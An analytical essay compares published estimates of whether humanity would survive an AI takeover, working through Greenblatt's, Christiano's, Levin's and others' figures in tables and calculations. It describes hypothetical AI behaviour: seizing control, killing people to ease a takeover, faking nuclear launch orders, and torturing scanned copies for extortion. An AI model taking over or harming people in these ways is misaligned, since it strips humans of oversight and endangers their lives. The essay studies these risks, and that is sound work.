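A 2023 letter asked a future superintelligence to spare humanity. One reader had "a disturbing feeling" about it. He thought such arguments might make extinction less likely only by making vast suffering more likely, because he was not confident that any of them would encourage an AI to give people lives worth living. He was also unsure whether the letter would have any effect.

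Whether such a plea does more good than harm depends on what sort of survival it leads to. Suppose a terrible future is bad enough to cancel out *k* decent ones, and a share *b* of the futures in which the plea saves humanity are terrible. The plea does good on balance only if

1 − *b* > *kb*, or *b* < 1 / (*k* + 1).

If one terrible future is as bad as ten decent ones are good, the plea is worth making as long as fewer than one in eleven of the futures it brings about are terrible. If it is as bad as a thousand decent ones are good, the limit is about one in a thousand. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering should make the plea only if they are certain it could never lead to a future with such suffering.

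An AI would need a reason to make people suffer, or to keep them in conditions that made them suffer. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to end up actively wanting to harm humans, but he describes two ways it might happen. First, training could leave the AI with a strange preference about people, because they feature so heavily in it. He expects the results to be far less bad than if an AI deliberately maximised suffering. Second, the AI could hurt people to extort something from others who care about them, which he thinks would probably be worse for the victims than death.

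Nesov gives outcomes of this kind a probability of about 1 percent, but he includes any warping of humanity that people would have rejected on reflection. A world of cheerful humans who had lost their music might qualify, so his figure is not an estimate of the probability of torture.

Storing scans of people could lead to more suffering than keeping them alive, since a living person can suffer for only one lifetime unless the AI extends it. The AI or a later buyer could run thousands of copies of a scan faster than real time and restart them whenever they wore out. Someone who feared this might prefer that the AI keep no scan of them, even if that meant losing any chance of revival.

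Some pleas carry more of this risk than others. An argument that humans might be useful, as research subjects or as a way to win the trust of aliens, gives the AI a reason to keep them but no reason to care how they feel. The farm animals in Nesov's comparison suffer because people have a use for them. Matolcsi's offer avoids much of this danger, because he would give the AI the full ten planets only if it had left people alive and free.

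## How likely is human survival after a takeover, and what are the estimates built from?

Greenblatt puts the chance that humanity would survive an AI takeover at about 75 percent, while figures from one of his readers imply a chance nearer 10 percent. Both estimates assume that a takeover has already happened, so neither is an estimate of the overall chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

### Overall risk and risk after a takeover

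The two probabilities are related as follows, where the upright bar means "given":

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover) + P(extinction from AI without a takeover).

The last term covers cases such as terrorists using AI to design a plague.

Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade, reported by Axios, was for the overall risk of extinction. Leaving aside extinction without a takeover, he would have to think a takeover more than 40 percent likely if he agreed with Greenblatt that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, but only slightly more than 10 percent likely if he thought all of them would. We can therefore infer very little from his figure about whether humans would survive a takeover.

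In Toronto that November, Christiano warned about an AI takeover, meaning a situation in which AIs "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the American military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He said a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He was vaguer about deaths, saying it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during the takeover or shortly afterwards. The subheading of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim than the one he made.

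If a takeover has a 50 percent chance of happening and, as Greenblatt estimates, would kill half of all people on average, each person has about a 25 percent chance of dying in one. That is enough to support Christiano's remark, reported by Gibbs, that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there. For someone with a 25 percent chance of being killed by AI, the chance of dying of cancer falls to about 19 percent. AI would then be the most likely single cause of death, although three in four people would die of something else.

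Christiano has also given several figures for different events and periods. In September, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he put the risk of losing control at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he said in November that the risk of takeover within a year was nearer 10 percent than 1 percent. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that in the same interview he gave a one-in-three chance that AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, though an AI that could do this might not try. Multiplying the 10 percent for takeover by Greenblatt's 25 percent gives a 2.5 percent chance of extinction from a takeover in the next year, but Christiano has not endorsed that figure.

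News reports often blur the distinction between human extinction and other bad outcomes. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) counted Christiano among those pioneers, though he had warned of losing control and said that most people "could die". Axios listed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction alongside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

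*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton giving a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years and, on another occasion, more than 50 percent for "the existential threat". The two figures are consistent if the second includes permanently losing control. One of Greenblatt's readers had to go back through his post to check whether his conclusion assumed a takeover. Greenblatt stated the assumption explicitly after the reader asked him to.

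| Who | What would happen | Assuming what | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | Nothing | Over 10 percent |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Humans lose control within three years | Nothing | 15 percent |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover within three years | AI develops as fast as possible | About 50 percent |
| Bensinger and colleagues, 2025 | Extinction | Researchers build superintelligence with roughly today's methods | "The expected outcome" |
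| Christiano, 2023 | Billions die | A takeover | About 50 percent |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Extinction | A takeover | About 25 percent |

### How Greenblatt reaches 25 percent

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if a takeover causes every human, broadly defined, to die within 300 years. He considers three causes of death: the AI's industrial growth, a wish to harm or alter people, and the takeover itself.

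His estimate for industrial growth has four steps:

1. There is an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares or because someone else would reward it.
2. There is a 20 percent chance that a small motive is not enough, for example because the AI is impatient or racing a rival. This gives 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent, which he rounds to 70.
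3. There is a 30 percent chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent in step 2 to 15. The result is now 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 percent.
4. The AI might not want to expand quickly, which makes survival slightly more likely.

That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity. Greenblatt puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15 percent but doesn't show how he got this number. It may be the chance that the AI has no motive to keep humans alive, since he gives an 85 percent chance that it has some motive and thinks everyone would die without one. The remaining 10 percent would then be cases in which the AI had a motive but saved only some people.

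| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25 percent | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| A wish to harm or alter people | 8 percent | 4 percent | Not given |
| The takeover itself | Not given | 5 percent | 25 percent |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent. Adding them slightly overstates the risk, because Greenblatt's takeover figures assume that industrial growth has not caused extinction, and because two causes could each be enough to kill everyone. If the causes are independent, the chance that humanity escapes all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 78 percent, so the chance of extinction is 22 percent. Greenblatt's "about 25 percent" is a reasonable rounding.

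Greenblatt estimates that if humanity avoids extinction, 35 percent of people would die on average. With a 25 percent chance of extinction, the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51 percent, which he gives as about 50. His other figures imply that, where humanity survives, industrial growth kills about 16 percent of people on average and the takeover about 21 percent. If another 3 percent die because the AI wants to harm people, the total is about 36 percent after allowing for overlap, which is close to his estimate of 35.

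The sum is therefore correct. Its starting figure of 85 percent has two parts, which Greenblatt estimated separately in a reply on the forum version of his Redwood Research notes. He gave a 35 percent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would give it enough reason to do so, provided that the AI cared about such trades and nobody offered more for something else. If these chances are independent, there is an 84 percent chance that the AI has at least one of the two motives.

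Greenblatt agrees that the two motives, trade and the AI's own kindness, are not independent. If humans, after thinking it over, would not give up resources to rescue other humans, he would expect less from both. The combined figure also depends on how many AIs meet the conditions for trade. If only four in five did, trade would supply a motive 60 percent of the time, and the combined figure would fall to 74 percent even if the two motives were independent.

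He had also become somewhat less optimistic by then. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent, and put the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25 percent. If the second figure also covers only industrial growth, his total for extinction rises to about 32 percent.

### Other estimates

Christiano wrote in a 2023 comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* that the chance of a takeover killing billions was more like 50 percent than 99. Greenblatt's 50 percent is a different measure, the average share of people killed. A 50 percent chance of billions dying could mean an average of one billion deaths, if two billion people would die, or four billion, if everyone would. Christiano did not give a figure for extinction.

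Another commenter under that post first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together these imply a 33 percent chance of extinction. The commenter later lowered the 50 percent estimate to about 20 percent.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes gave figures that imply a much lower chance of survival. This reader put the chance that an AI would have even a small motive to keep humans alive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. They gave 1 percent to the AI caring about people, 1 percent to trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 percent to trade with aliens. For trade with aliens to provide a motive, the aliens would have to mind that humans in particular were gone, even if a trillion other happy beings existed elsewhere.

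Levin, who expects a takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone, gave three figures:

- 29 percent for extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions;
- 8 percent for a superintelligence killing between 1 and 99 percent of people;
- 63 percent for it killing fewer than 1 percent.

These figures do not assume a takeover. Levin says that after a takeover the expected share of people killed is about 89 percent. He doesn't show the calculation, but the result follows if the first two groups contain all the takeovers and the middle group loses half its people on average:

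(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) = 33 / 37 ≈ 89 percent.

This excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the expected share would fall to 33/47, or about 70 percent. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt could therefore come from how likely they think such takeovers are.

Some forecasters expect takeover and extinction to go together. According to an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 project, expects both by default because superintelligent AIs could pursue their goals better without humans.

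Surveys rarely ask about extinction and disempowerment separately. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which ran on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, is an exception. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and noted that an earlier survey of thousands of AI experts had combined the two outcomes. The median estimate among 12 respondents was a 15 percent chance of mass loss of life. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15 percent, though fewer people answered that question. About 80 percent of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as "doom". These samples are far too small to support firm conclusions.

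### Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent

The pessimistic reader's figure can be put into Greenblatt's calculation in place of his 85 percent. Let *m* be the chance that the AI has some motive to keep humans alive. If everyone dies when it has none, and Greenblatt's other figures stay the same, the chance of extinction is

1 − *m* × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 1 − 0.91*m*.

Each ten percentage points taken off *m* add about nine to the chance of extinction.

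| Chance of some motive | Where the figure comes from | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 percent | Greenblatt's notes | 22 percent | 50 percent |
| 35 percent | Greenblatt's later figure for the AI's own care, without trade | 68 percent | 80 percent |
| 15 percent | The reader's upper figure | 86 percent | 91 percent |
| 10 percent | The reader's lower figure | 91 percent | 94 percent |

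Someone who accepts nearly all of Greenblatt's reasoning, including his view of how much AIs would care about humans, but expects nothing from trade would still think extinction more likely than not.

The size of the change depends on how one explains Greenblatt's 15 percent chance of extinction from industrial growth. The table assumes that these are the cases in which the AI has no motive to keep humans alive. Some people might instead survive industrial growth even if the AI had no effective reason to keep them. Greenblatt gives a 25 percent chance that growth kills a large share of people, which includes the 15 percent chance of extinction. If that proportion stays the same, the reader's figures give a total chance of extinction of 57 to 59 percent. But that possibility is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's view that a dominant AI with no motive to keep humans would leave no survivors.

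Moderate changes to the other inputs matter much less. Doubling the chance of extinction from the takeover itself, from 5 to 10 percent, raises the total risk of extinction from 22 to 27 percent. Doubling the figure for a wish to harm people raises the total to 26 percent. But one commenter thought the most plausible route to extinction, by far, was an AI killing people to make its takeover easier. Giving that route a 50 percent chance raises the total to 59 percent, even with Greenblatt's 85 percent for motives.

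### Evidence and judgement

Some of the inputs have evidence behind them. Cosmologists can calculate how many galaxies an AI would lose by waiting a month, but the length of the delay is a guess. Human history and experiments on today's models give weak evidence about whether an AI would care slightly about humans. Greenblatt's figure for deaths during the takeover rests partly on his disputed comparison with human coups.

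One of Greenblatt's readers worried that an AI might start a nuclear war by faking launch orders, then rebuild with a few surviving robots. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the reader accepted that his higher figure was probably out of date. Facts about weapons and food supplies can therefore improve the estimate of how many people such a war would kill, but they cannot show whether an AI would choose to start one.

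Greenblatt thought trade accounted for perhaps 60 percent of the case that an AI would have a small motive to keep humans alive. That figure is almost entirely judgement, because nobody has observed trade with aliens or acausal trade. The 20 percent chance that a small motive would fail and the 4 percent chance of extinction because the AI wants to harm people are also guesses.

Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort" and was disappointed when LessWrong featured them instead of something better. Christiano likewise says his percentages express personal beliefs and do not come from a precise or stable model. One reader doubted that anyone knows enough to put a number on the question. Still, the numbers make it easier to see what people disagree about. For example, Greenblatt and his critic differ mainly over a single input.

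### Does the answer matter?

Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10 or a 90 percent chance of causing extinction. Christiano says a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of billions dying would be unacceptable. He says he also cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, which a takeover would prevent even if everyone lived.

Their view holds for anyone who will accept only a small risk. In the December 2025 poll, the few people who answered that question gave a median of 1 percent as the lowest chance of doom that would make developing AGI unacceptable. Christiano's September figure for losing control within three years was 15 percent. Combining it with Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover gives about a 4 percent chance of extinction, while combining it with a 90 percent chance gives about 14 percent. Both are well above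 1 percent. But someone who would accept a 10 percent risk of extinction, and didn't mind disempowerment, would develop AGI on the first estimate and not on the second.

One of Soares's critics argued that the answer also matters for honesty, because most people care greatly whether they die. The critic said that telling people everyone will almost certainly die, if that is false, is like a climate activist claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares denied misleading anyone. He said that every plausible future he could see after such a takeover involved something he would count as death. He also doubted that most people, if they thought about it carefully, would care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and those they love.

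Some decisions depend on how many people a takeover would kill. Greenblatt notes that measures which fail to prevent a takeover in the long run could still save lives by stopping earlier attempts. A government losing a war against an AI might surrender to spare its people further fighting if it expected most of them to survive under the AI's rule. If it expected the AI to kill them all, it would have reason to fight on with every weapon it had, including those that would kill many of its own people.
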